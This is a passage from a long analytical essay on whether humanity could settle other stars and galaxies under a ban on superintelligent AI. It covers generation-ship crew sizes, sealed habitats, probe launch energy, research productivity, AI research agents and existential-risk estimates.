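where *N* is the effective number of parents in each generation and *t* is the number of generations. A ship of 450 people might have about 200 parents per generation. Over 6,300 years, or about 175 generations, it would lose roughly 35% of its diversity.

The anthropologist Cameron Smith gave far larger estimates in *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014). He thought 14,000 to 44,000 people would be enough for a voyage of only 150 years, and recommended 40,000. He based these numbers on population genetics and the smallest populations at which other vertebrates survive in the wild, and assumed at least one severe catastrophe on the way.

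The estimates differ mainly because the researchers had different goals. Marin and Beluffi looked for the smallest crew that could complete the voyage under strict rules. Smith, whom *Want to Colonize an Alien Planet?* quoted as asking whether people wanted to "just squeak by," wanted about 10,000 healthy people to arrive, even after a disaster that nobody on board could escape.

Smith and Marin later worked together on *World ships*, which suggests modules of about 1,000 people, roughly the average size of the early farming villages they surveyed. A ship might have several modules, so that people could marry someone from another module but close the doors between modules during an epidemic. This precaution matters because in one of Smith's simulations, a village that started with 1,000 people could not recover from a catastrophe.

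Genetic diversity may be the easiest part of this problem. Embryos kept frozen for about 30 years have developed into healthy children, and a ship could carry many thousands of embryos in a small freezer. If the embryos stayed viable for centuries, women on board could carry some of them to term and restore diversity the crew had lost. The minimum crew size would then depend on how many people were needed to withstand accidents and maintain the necessary skills.

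Preserving the necessary skills could take far more people than preserving genetic diversity. Zach Weinersmith, who co-wrote *A City on Mars*, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a settlement on Mars would probably need about a million people to survive without Earth, and perhaps many times more. He gave the example of microchips, whose production depends on a world economy of billions of people. A crew would supply the judgment that a simple probe lacks, but it would face the same difficulty in making all its own parts. It would need parts even during the voyage. Hein and colleagues report that a large generation ship would have to repair or replace several components every second, or about 95 million a year at a rate of three a second.

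The crew wouldn't need a million people on arrival, though. A thousand settlers whose population doubled every 50 years would pass a million in 500 years. Until then they could use simpler chips than Earth does, rely on spares they had brought for the lightest and most complicated parts, and have robots with narrow AI do much of the factory work.

### Living in a sealed world

The longest that people have lived in a sealed ecosystem without outside oxygen is 17 months. Eight people entered Biosphere 2, a complex of greenhouses in Arizona, in 1991 and stayed for two years, growing their food and recycling their waste. But microbes in the rich soil used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, and much of the carbon dioxide the microbes gave off reacted with the building's concrete, so the plants could not turn it back into oxygen. After those 17 months, the operators had to pump in oxygen.

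Do the Math's *Biosphere Theatrics* (2025) takes this as proof that the idea could never have worked, because the ecosystem barely kept eight people alive and was still losing species. mceglowski, in *Mars For The Rest of Us*, is more impressed, noting that the complex leaked less air than the Space Shuttle and that nobody has since beaten its 17 months. The experiment shows how far sealed habitats have to go, since even the 423-year trip would last about 300 times as long as those 17 months. It is weaker evidence that they must fail, because the builders included a miniature rainforest and ocean, which a ship could do without.

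A much simpler system did better. Beihang University in Beijing ran a sealed habitat called Lunar Palace 1 with three people for 105 days in 2014, recycling 97% of its material. In a later trial, two crews of four took turns living there for a total of 370 days, with a longest single stay of 200 days, and the habitat recycled 98.2%. It recycled all of its oxygen and water but produced only 73% of the crew's food by dry weight and recovered about two-thirds of the solid waste. Carbon dioxide built up after a crew with a faster metabolism moved in, and the buildup slowed the plants, which made the problem worse. The operators corrected it by adjusting the lighting and the fermentation of waste. The Beihang team is now preparing experiments for a space station and the Moon.

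If each person uses 20 kilograms of food, water and oxygen a day, the missing 1.8% comes to about 130 kilograms a year. That is 55 tons per person over 423 years, more than half the ring-shaped ship's mass per person, and over 800 tons on the 6,300-year trip. At 99.9% closure, the 423-year voyage would need only about 3 tons per person. Dried food can't make up the shortfall because its vitamins break down, so *Numerical constraints on the size of generation ships from total energy expenditure* (2019) recommends farming on board. Marin's team estimated that 500 people with a diet that included meat and dairy would need 0.45 square kilometers of farmland, or 900 square meters per person, 30 times as much as Lunar Palace used.

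Nothing in these trials suggests a physical limit on recycling. Engineers still need to recover more of the solid waste and show that a habitat stays stable for centuries. They could do both close to Earth, where the crew could evacuate instead of dying if the habitat failed.

### Radiation, gravity and children

Radiation in deep space is a serious danger, but enough shielding will stop most of it. Hein and colleagues suggest using the braking fuel as a shield, although the ship would burn it during the last years of the trip. The long-term effects of deep-space radiation are uncertain because almost everyone who has spent months in space stayed close to Earth, where the planet's magnetic field gives some protection. Lunar crews have gone farther, but only for a few weeks in total.

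Weightlessness does more obvious harm. Weinersmith said that astronauts lose about 1% of the density of some bones each month, even with intense exercise, and that nobody has stayed in space longer than 437 days. A generation ship can avoid this by rotating, which presses people against the floor as gravity does. His warnings about low gravity apply mainly to planets and moons, and settlers who grew up in a rotating ship could keep living in rotating habitats after arrival.

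Pregnancy and childhood are harder to judge. Researchers have sent rats, fish, geckos and quail eggs into space, but they have never had a laboratory there for breeding successive generations of mammals. Some of the experiments went well, while others produced deformed cells or stillbirths, and nobody knows whether radiation, weightlessness or stress was the cause. Weinersmith thinks that finding out would take decades, beginning with simple animals, and that having children in space before then would be a vast experiment on babies. This is a strong argument against a city on Mars in 30 years but a weak one against leaving for another star in 500, since a longtermist can wait for the animal studies.

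### Robinson's case against generation ships

In Scientific American's *What Will It Take for Humans to Colonize the Milky Way?*, the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson raises broader objections. An ark must be large to keep its ecosystem healthy but small to save fuel, and he argues that no size may satisfy both. The bacteria in our bodies evolved with us on Earth, and he doubts anyone could model in advance how they would change on board. The crew would need permission to have children and would have to do whatever jobs kept the ship running, which he thinks would require something like a totalitarian state. If they arrived, the planet would be either alive, and might poison them, or dead, and would take centuries to make habitable.

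The argument about size is the least convincing. A bigger ship needs proportionally more fuel, but it isn't harder to stop. The ring-shaped ship carries five tons of propellant for each ton of structure. The largest design that Hein and colleagues list is 220,000 times heavier and carries about four tons for each ton of structure, though it flies at half the speed. Arriving is also easier if the settlers don't need a planet. People whose ancestors had lived in an ark for four centuries could stay in it while they built others from asteroids.

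His social objection is better. Marin and Beluffi's crews survived only because someone could suspend births, and people born on the ship would live under rules they had never agreed to. Hein and colleagues expect ordinary small-town lives and note that early farming villages supported themselves for thousands of years. But a ship's crew couldn't leave if they were unhappy, as those villagers could. A larger ship with several separate communities would give people more choice, but the crew's descendants still couldn't consent to the voyage beforehand.

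In his novel *Aurora*, Robinson argues that no starship voyage with a human crew will work. Baxter, Benford and Miller (2015) replied that such a strong claim needs a powerful and consistent argument. In his essay, Robinson takes a more moderate view, calling the project extremely difficult and very unlikely to succeed, but not impossible. He would first want a sustainable civilization on Earth, long practice with an ark orbiting the Sun, and robotic surveys of nearby stars, which together would take several centuries. This would demand an enormous amount of any government, but by Ord's figures the delay would lose less than a ten-millionth of the reachable galaxies. The practice ark would also test the social objection, though imperfectly, because its residents could still leave.

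### Embryos without parents

Sending frozen embryos alone would avoid most of these problems, since embryos need no farms or government on the way. The difficulty is raising the first children after arrival. Hein and Baxter point out that the ship would have to supply the right microbes, which children may normally pick up from the people around them. An earlier proposal relied on androids with good language skills to act as parents, but Hein and Baxter cite the anthropologist Ian Tattersall's prediction that children without adults would develop pathologically and the group would die out.

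Software can now hold a conversation with a child, which looked like the hardest part when Hein and Baxter wrote in 2018. But a parent also has to notice an illness, stop a fight and decide when a twelve-year-old is ready to use an airlock. A machine that did all this for 20 years without human supervision would be the kind of autonomous, general-purpose agent that ban (b) forbids. Dividing the work among a feeding machine, a medical monitor and a tutor wouldn't help much, because something would still have to resolve conflicts between them. Only ban (a) clearly allows robot parents. Governments could make an exception to ban (b) for them, since the job doesn't require superhuman ability, but the same reasoning would justify an exception for agents that run probes.

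### The Milky Way and beyond

Crews could probably settle the Milky Way if their civilization lasted long enough to perfect the ships. Suppose each voyage covers 10 light years at 1% of the speed of light, and each new settlement needs 1,000 years before it can launch its own ships. Settlement then spreads at half the ships' speed and crosses the galaxy, which is about 100,000 light years wide, in 20 million years. If each settlement needs 10,000 years, the crossing takes 110 million years. During the crossing, about 0.4% of the reachable galaxies would move out of range in the faster case and a little over 2% in the slower one. As with probes, many voyages could fail without stopping the expansion.

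Crossing to another galaxy is a different matter. These are the travel times to Andromeda.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Time as measured on Earth | Time on board |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 250 million years | 250 million years |
| 10% | 25 million years | 25 million years |
| 50% | 5 million years | 4.3 million years |
| 99% | 2.5 million years | 360,000 years |

Even at 99% of the speed of light, when time on board runs seven times slower than on Earth, the voyage would last longer than our species has existed. Fuel for braking is a lesser obstacle. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures imply that a fusion rocket stopping from half the speed of light must initially weigh about 670 times as much as its payload. A 100,000-ton ship for 1,000 people would then weigh 67 million tons after launch, not much more than the ring-shaped ship with full tanks.

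Keeping people alive for that long looks impossible in practice. Even with 99.99% recycling, losses over 4.3 million years would exceed 3,000 tons per person. A ship the size of a small moon could carry enough to replace these losses, but its society would have to keep the machinery working for more than 100,000 generations without a complete failure. The society might also evolve into something that no longer cared about the mission.

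Armstrong and Sandberg's probes avoid this problem because their cargo stays inert. A living crew can't stay inert, and nobody knows how to freeze and revive an adult. Embryos, or the genetic data to make them, might last, but they would need a capable adult or machine at the destination. Ban (b) would still let emulated people fill that role if anyone learned to make them. Under ban (c), which also forbids emulated people, humanity could plausibly settle the Milky Way and perhaps, with extraordinary luck, a few neighboring galaxies, but almost none of the rest of the cosmic endowment.

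## Whether human research and industry would get that far

Human crews could spread slowly through the Milky Way, but only machines that can lie dormant for a very long time and leave at a large fraction of the speed of light could reach most other galaxies. Launching enough of them would take far more energy than humanity now uses. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how much, and under a permanent ban on superintelligence, human researchers and industry would have to find a way to supply it.

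### Speed and launch energy

Armstrong and Sandberg considered four probes, each carrying a 30-gram replicator. A fixed launcher in the solar system accelerates each probe, which then coasts and uses any rocket it carries to stop.

| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Braking rocket | Probe mass | Galaxies within reach | Energy to launch to all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fission | 35 tons | 116 million | 1.13 × 10²⁹ joules |
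| 80% | Fusion | 15 tons | 762 million | 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 4.13 billion | 5.27 × 10²⁹ joules |
| 99% | None | 1 kilogram | 4.13 billion | 9.05 × 10²⁸ joules |

The probe without a rocket would suit the most distant galaxies, because the expansion of space would remove most of its speed on the way. The energy figures include spare probes. Armstrong and Sandberg allowed for two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at 99% of light speed, where hitting a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram would release about as much energy as a grenade. Their totals are lower than Ord's 20 billion galaxies partly because they counted only bright galaxies.

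Launch speed matters far more than launch date. Probes that leave at half the speed of light reach less than 3% as many galaxies as probes that leave at 99%, because a coasting probe slows down relative to the galaxies around it as space expands. Settlers could regain speed by stopping in one galaxy and launching again, but even if they kept up half the speed of light throughout, they would reach only about an eighth of the volume reachable at nearly the speed of light. A civilization that never got beyond fission rockets would therefore lose more of the endowment than one that waited 10 billion years and then left at nearly the speed of light.

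If a permanent ban kept engineering at a lower level forever, people could reach far fewer galaxies, even if they did launch probes. If the ban only slowed progress, they could wait for better rockets. Moving from fission to fusion multiplies the number of galaxies probes can reach by more than six, and waiting 10 million years for fusion loses about 0.2% of them.

### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg propose powering the launches with a Dyson swarm, a large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and they assume the swarm would turn a third of that into usable power. Mercury would supply the material. Half of the planet would be enough to cover a sphere as wide as its orbit with mirrors half a millimeter thick, which is thicker than necessary.

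The work starts with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A tenth of the energy is used to launch material off the planet, and the rest is used for refining or lost as waste. Machines take five years to make the material into collectors and put them in orbit. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the digging, and growth soon becomes exponential. Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years, most of it in the last four.

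The swarm could then launch probes to every galaxy in the table within six hours, even in the fusion case, which needs the most energy. If each replicator weighed 500 tons, like the one Freitas designed, the launches would take 750 to 11,400 years.

Armstrong and Sandberg think a major government could set up a small mine of this kind today, at great expense. But the 31-year schedule depends on fully automating the work of mining, refining, making and placing collectors, and building factories that build more factories. Producing hundreds of millions of probes also requires full automation, as does everything the replicators do on arrival. If ten billion people split the supervision of Mercury's removal equally, each would be responsible for 33 billion tons.

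Ban (b) would stop people from handing the project over to autonomous, general-purpose AI agents. But the work on Mercury is repetitive, and a radio signal from Earth takes at most about 12 minutes to arrive, so narrow machines could probably do most of the work, with people handling the exceptions.

### A much smaller swarm

A patient civilization could also manage with far less than a full swarm. In the fission case, the launcher wastes half the energy, so the power stations have to supply 2.26 × 10²⁹ joules for 231 million launches. Each launch takes about as much energy as the world now uses in 18 months.

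| Usable power | Material for collectors | Launch time with 30-gram replicators | Launch time with 500-ton replicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| World energy use today, about 2 × 10¹³ watts | None | 360 million years | Millions of billions of years |
| A billionth of the Sun's output | About a trillion tons | 19,000 years | 310 billion years |
| A thousandth of the Sun's output | About the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid | 7 days | 310,000 years |
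| A full swarm, a third of the Sun's output | Mercury | Half an hour | 940 years |

With small replicators, a billionth of the Sun's output would be plenty. Spending 19,000 years on the launches would put less than four millionths of the reachable galaxies out of range. This version would take a trillion tons of material, roughly what people on Earth now mine and harvest in ten years, so it would need far less automation than dismantling a planet. Collectors could also help build more collectors, though slowly. Starting from one square kilometer, the 27 doublings needed would take 1,350 years at 50 years each.

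Armstrong and Sandberg add that people could aim the probes at clusters of galaxies and let them spread out from there, which might cut the energy needed by a factor of 100 or even 1,000. With a 1,000-fold cut, today's power supply could launch all the probes in 360,000 years, if people used it for nothing else.

These savings depend on the replicator being tiny. With 500-ton replicators, people would need about a thousandth of the Sun's output, which would take a project on the scale of Ceres. The savings also depend on the braking rocket. Armstrong and Sandberg admit that the fission rocket is probably their least conservative assumption, because it extracts 90% of the energy theoretically available. At 50%, by their formula, the probe would be about 100 times heavier, and a full swarm would take two days to launch the probes instead of half an hour. The smallest swarm in the table would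 take nearly two million years, which is still acceptable.

Armstrong and Sandberg gave few details of the launcher, and it may be harder to build than the collectors. Suppose it is an electromagnetic gun and the probe can withstand 10,000 times Earth's gravity, as the electronics in some artillery shells can. To reach half the speed of light, the probe would need a barrel about as long as the distance from Earth to the Sun. A laser or particle beam could push the probe without a barrel, but it would have to be extremely powerful. Armstrong and Sandberg point to the many proposals for such systems and would be very surprised if none of them worked.

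### Whether growth has to continue

If human energy use grew by 2% a year, it would reach a billionth of the Sun's output in about 500 years and the Sun's entire output in about 1,540 years. At 1% a year, it would take about 990 and 3,070 years, respectively.

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, according to Axios' *How economic growth can endure as population growth slows* (2021). That is only a tenth of the time needed to match the Sun's power output, so it is weak evidence that growth would continue for long enough. Most of the growth would also have to happen in space, because only about half a billionth of the Sun's output reaches Earth.

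People could build a swarm of solar collectors without a thousand years of rising incomes. Once machines can make collectors from local rock, the power supply grows with the number of machines, without any new discoveries. Researchers have to supply a limited set of inventions, including a factory that can copy itself, a launcher, and a rocket that still fires after millions of years. The danger is that research might stop before they finish.

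### Are ideas running out?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two parts:

economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* found that research effort in the United States had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had fallen by a little less than half, so each unit of research added 1/41 as much to growth. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years had come to take 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and the trend was similar for crop yields and for treatments for cancer and heart disease. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* discusses further evidence of declining research productivity.

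Warsh, in *The great productivity stagnation*, quotes Bloom and colleagues' summary that research productivity halves every 13 years. If that continued for a thousand years, productivity would fall to almost nothing. But Bloom and colleagues suggest that it may have fallen so fast in fields such as computer chips because rapidly growing research effort used up the easier ideas. If so, the decline depends on how much people have already discovered, and it would slow down if research slowed down.

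In its comment on the paper, Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether exponential growth is the right benchmark. It is the wrong one for building starships, because human researchers only have to reach a certain level of technology, however slowly.

The economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, used an equation that shows how progress would slow. In Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, it is

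growth rate of A = α · N^λ · A^(−β)

Here *A* is the stock of knowledge, measured by how productive it makes people, and *N* is the population. The constant *α* reflects how good people are at finding ideas, *λ* allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and *β* is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Jones takes *β* to be about 3 if *λ* is 1, or about 2 if *λ* is 3/4. The equation assumes that everyone contributes to discovery, that nobody forgets anything useful, and that machines do no research.

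If the population stays constant, the solution is

A(t) / A(0) = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

where *g* is the current growth rate. Starting from 1% a year, productivity would be 7 to 14 times today's level after 10,000 years and 31 to 141 times after a million. For comparison, 150 years of growth at 2% multiplied American incomes by about 20. Progress would become extremely slow but would never stop.

The same data suggest that humanity has not been doing serious research for long. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort grew by 4.3% a year. If it had always grown at that rate, all past research would equal about 23 years of work at today's level. A population that stayed the same size for a million years would do more than 40,000 times as much.

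A million years of research might still not produce an intergalactic probe. Nobody knows what level of productivity in Jones's equation corresponds to one, and some inventions may be beyond human minds however long people work on them. Discovery might also end if learning enough to contribute to a subject eventually took longer than a working life, which the equation doesn't allow for. Bloom and colleagues cite evidence that inventors are getting older when they first receive a patent and that research teams are growing, apparently because newcomers have more to learn. People could delay the end of discovery by dividing subjects more finely and using AI to search and explain what others already know.

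### A shrinking population

Jones's main concern is that the assumption of a constant population may be wrong. To keep a population steady, women need to have slightly more than two children on average. He used figures of 1.8 children per woman in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain.

If the population shrinks by 1% a year indefinitely, all the research it will ever do amounts to 100 to 133 years at today's rate. Jones calculated that incomes would level off at 60% to 90% above the present level while the number of people dwindled toward zero, which he calls the "Empty Planet" result. With a 1% decline each year, eight billion people would become one person in about 2,300 years. A falling population therefore can't produce the long plateau in the argument from stagnation, in which humanity lives for another 100,000 years much as it does now, because the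 decline would have to stop or humanity would die out long before then.

Jones also found that, in his model, waiting too long to raise birth rates could make the decline permanent. Once productivity growth falls below about 0.1% a year, extra children add so few useful ideas that even the best policy lets the population shrink. But this result depends on how much people in the model care about having descendants. A society that cared more about future people could still choose to grow.

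The philosopher William MacAskill worries about both trends in his book *What We Owe the Future*. Crooked Timber's critical post *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* summarizes his argument as saying that stagnation is inevitable because innovation keeps getting harder and fertility falls as countries grow richer, with an implied limit on Earth's population. Jones's equation doesn't show that stagnation is inevitable, since a population that merely levels off keeps making discoveries. A limit on Earth's population also doesn't apply to people living in space habitats.

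The case for a slowdown within the next century or two is much stronger. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* highlights an estimate that about 1.7 percentage points of America's 2% annual growth since the 1950s came from temporary sources. One such source is the rising share of people who work in research, which can't rise forever.

A permanent slowdown is harder to believe. For the population to keep falling, every group with large families would have to start having smaller ones, and no new group with large families could replace it. A community of a million people that grew by 2% a year would reach eight billion in about 450 years. Jones lists such growth among the ways his result could fail, along with medical advances that let people live indefinitely and AI that helps produce ideas.

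### What AI adds, and what a ban would remove

AI was already doing a great deal of research by late 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. In his account, summarized in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge describes how he guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

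AI agents have also solved major problems with much less help. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) give the example of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI announced in September that its AI had solved it. Chandra and colleagues also tested agents on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading expert about a day or less. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right without hints, at an average cost of under three dollars. Several of its answers looked wrong until the experts found mistakes in their own solutions.

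Agents were much less reliable when they had to run a whole project. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) took 56 tasks from physicists' own research, which had taken an average of about 270 days. The agents had ten hours to read the literature, choose a method, get the right results and write a paper. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 27.4% of its attempts. The physicists examined GPT-6 Astra's failures and found that it usually knew enough physics but reasoned carelessly or lacked an expert's sense of what was important. It sometimes checked a result with a method that relied on the same mistaken assumption as the result itself. These weaknesses may not last, since the previous version of Opus had succeeded in only 9.5% of its attempts.

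In AI research, models can also compete with human experts at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models and 24 human experts on a set of research problems. They proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent carried out the work. Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores were doubling in a little over 14 months.

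Ban (b) would forbid the agents in all three of these tests, because they worked on their own and could work on many kinds of problems. It would also forbid an agent that solved the Navier–Stokes problem unsupervised. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is closer to what the ban would allow, since a person directed the search. To comply, though, Alpöge would have had to use Claude only to answer his questions and check his steps, not to pursue the proof by itself.

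Most of what AI can contribute doesn't require agents. A physicist could still ask a tool for each step of a calculation, and Chandra and colleagues say that people are needed anyway to choose problems and set directions. In Jones's equation, a tool that makes everyone ten times better at finding ideas has the same effect as ten times as many years of research. A longtermist can wait the extra years, so if the population holds steady, tool AI makes surprisingly little difference to whether people eventually reach the required technology.

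The difference is much larger if the population shrinks. Tools that made researchers 1,000 times as productive would turn the remaining 100 years' worth of research into 100,000 years' worth. Ban (a) would also allow AI researchers of about human level. The amount of research would then depend on how many computers people could build, and a falling birth rate would no longer end it. A strict version of the ban might limit how many of these agents could run together, but even a modest number could keep working for a very long time.

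The tests are also better evidence about some parts of the project than others. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan relies on known physics, so better theoretical calculations would not remove its main obstacles, which are in manufacturing and reliability. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that gave quick feedback, with no more than 40 hours of computing for each attempt. Neither an engineer nor an AI can find out that quickly whether a rocket will fire after a million years.

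### Smarter and longer-lived researchers

People could also get better researchers, most easily by finding talent that the world now wastes. *For Our Posterity* mentions gifted people whom science has missed because of poverty in China and India or because barriers discouraged women from becoming inventors. Recruiting such people could increase the number of excellent researchers even if the total population fell, although this gain can happen only once.

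Genetic enhancement, which Yudkowsky and Soares favor as a way to solve the alignment problem, could go further. If it raised average intelligence by 15 IQ points and the spread stayed the same, about 40 times as many people would reach a level that only one person in 30,000 reaches today. Each round of enhancement would take a generation and might have side effects that nobody noticed for decades.

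In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom was much less hopeful about brain implants. Surgery can cause infections and damage thinking, and the eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits a second, so healthy people can get most of the benefit from a screen. Longer lives look more useful, because scientists who worked for centuries would have time to master subjects that now take half a career to learn.

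Enhancement creates a difficulty for the ban. Bostrom thought that biological improvements alone might eventually produce a weak form of superintelligence. A ban on every superintelligent mind would then have to limit how intelligent people could become, which would be far more intrusive than limiting computer chips. If governments exempted people, enhanced researchers could keep working on interstellar travel, but they would also be better than anyone today at working out how to build the machines the ban was meant to prevent.

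## Whether a civilization without superintelligence would last long enough

Human researchers with tool AI might need a few centuries to settle other stars, or many thousands of years. The delay would put few galaxies out of reach, but people have to survive it. If the risk of an existential catastrophe is *r* in every century, the chance of getting through *n* centuries is

(1 − r)ⁿ

| Risk per century | Chance of lasting 1,500 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
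|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 6% | About 1 in 80 million | Practically none |
| 9% | 24% | 0.008% | Practically none |
| 1% | 86% | 37% | Practically none |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

A fast schedule for a crewed route would take about 1,500 years: 500 years of preparation, the 423-year voyage to Proxima Centauri, and another 500 years for a thousand settlers to become a million. Humanity could then survive a disaster on Earth. A civilization that needed a million years would have to keep its extinction risk at around 0.01% a century, roughly the risk that natural hazards alone seem to pose.

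### Risks other than AI

The length of time humans have survived puts a rough limit on the risk of extinction from natural disasters. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If the risk were 1% per century, the chance of surviving this long would be less than one in a trillion. With a risk of 0.1% per century, the chance would be 5%, and with 0.01%, it would be 74%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only a species that has survived can observe its own record. But other mammal species typically last about a million years, which also suggests a risk of around 0.01% per century. Ord gives the same figure for natural risk in his 2020 book *The Precipice*.

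Human-made risk has no such record, because people have had nuclear weapons for only about 80 years and the ability to engineer viruses for less. Ord therefore relied on his own judgment of the research. For the next hundred years, he puts engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made dangers at about 1 in 30 each, and a mixed group that includes nanotechnology and permanent dystopia at 1 in 50. He gives nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage 1 in 1,000 each. Together with natural causes, these add up to about 9%, compared with 10% for AI alone. More than half of the 9% comes from the two vaguest categories, the unforeseen dangers and the mixed group.

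Ord says that his numbers are meant to show the right order of magnitude and that each could easily be off by a factor of three. Civilization's chance of lasting 1,500 years is 63% if the true total without AI is 3%, but below 1% if that total is 27%. The forum essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* doubts that anyone can be even this precise.

A forecasting tournament in 2022 produced much lower estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics. They worked in teams and explained their reasoning in writing. Because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, the organizers rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. Rose Hadshar and the institute compared the superforecasters' median estimates with Ord's.

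| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | 0.01% | 0.0043% |
| All causes | 17% | 1% |

The two columns measure slightly different things. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if its population fell below 5,000, while Ord's definition also covers a collapse or dystopia from which humanity never recovers.

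Removing AI from the superforecasters' total leaves a risk of about 0.6%, or 0.8% a century. Adding up the other causes in the table instead gives about 0.12% a century. The chance of lasting 10,000 years is 45% at the higher rate and 89% at the lower one. On Ord's figures, it is less than one in 10,000.

Apart from AI, the biggest disagreement about a specific danger is over engineered pathogens, where Ord's estimate is 330 times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters' estimate also had the least discussion behind it. The tournament's funders worried about spreading dangerous ideas, so the organizers asked this question only once, in a survey after the main tournament. There is also little reason in general to prefer superforecasters to experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups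 did about equally well on 38 questions settled by mid-2025, although none of these questions tests anyone's ability to forecast a century ahead.

Someone who can't decide between these estimates shouldn't average the risks before applying the formula, because that hides the cases that matter most, as it does with the number of alien civilizations. The average of 9% and 0.8% is 4.9%, which gives less than a 1% chance of lasting 10,000 years. But if each estimate has an even chance of being right, the chance of lasting that long is over 22%, nearly all of it from the case where the lower one is right. With the same odds, the chance of lasting 1,500 years is 57%.

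### Disasters that people survive

The superforecasters thought catastrophe was much more likely than extinction. They gave a 9% chance that, by 2100, some disaster would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and AI accounted for about 2 percentage points of that. If the other 7 points reflect a constant rate, a civilization would suffer roughly nine such disasters in 10,000 years. Each might set it back by decades or centuries, which a longtermist can tolerate as long as people rebuild. Recovering from disasters may therefore matter as much as preventing them.

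Newer forecasts give similar numbers for disasters on this scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel of experts to imagine different rates of AI progress up to 2030. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans, the median expert puts the risk of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from all causes and 10% from AI, which leaves about 5% for all other causes.

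The same experts put the risk from AI at 2% in a world where it remains no more than a capable assistant to human workers. Of their scenarios, this is the closest to ban (b), which leaves people with tool AI. Ignoring the risk from AI therefore makes a ban look safer than it would be, since people could still use a tool to design a weapon or attack a power grid.

### The time of perils

A civilization can survive a high risk if the risk doesn't last long. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that technological species pass through a "time of perils", when they have the power to destroy themselves but haven't yet learned to control it. On this hypothesis, the risk will stay high for a few centuries and then, if humanity survives, become very low. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think the present risk is high need this hypothesis to claim that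 reducing the risk has astronomical value.

Suppose that every century is worth *v* and the risk never changes. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) / r

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four times as much as the present century. At Ord's 9%, which excludes the risk from AI, it is worth about ten times as much. A ban that removed all danger from AI and changed nothing else would therefore leave humanity with an expected future of about a thousand years.

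If the risk stays high, the future is worth much less, even if civilization expands into space. Thorstad also considers a case where value grows with the cube of time, much as in Tarsney's model. In that case, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 75 million times as much as the present century if the risk starts at 0.2%, but only 60 times as much if it starts at 20%.

Things look very different if the danger passes. Let the risk be *r* for *N* centuries and much lower afterwards, and let *V* be the value of the safe future. If people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, nearly all of the possible gain comes from the term

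f · r · (1 − r)^(N−1) · V

If extinction risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 times as much as the present century. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the cut is worth 27 times as much. If it lasts 50, the cut is worth a tenth as much, because humanity will almost certainly die out before reaching safety.

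Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a fall and finds all of them too weak. One is that humanity will become wiser. He grants that countries might cooperate more, but points out that a world government would have at most about 20 times as much reason to protect humanity as a country with 5% of the world's population has now, because it would represent at most about 20 times as many people. He also doubts that voters would accept a government far more patient than they are.

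Growing wealth is another possible reason. In a model by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer, so they spend more on safety. Risk rises at first, then falls toward zero. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he objects that the dangers pessimists fear most come from new technology rather than consumption. Safety research can also create dangers. Deudney, for example, worries that asteroid deflection could be misused. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, but each country has an incentive to let others pay.

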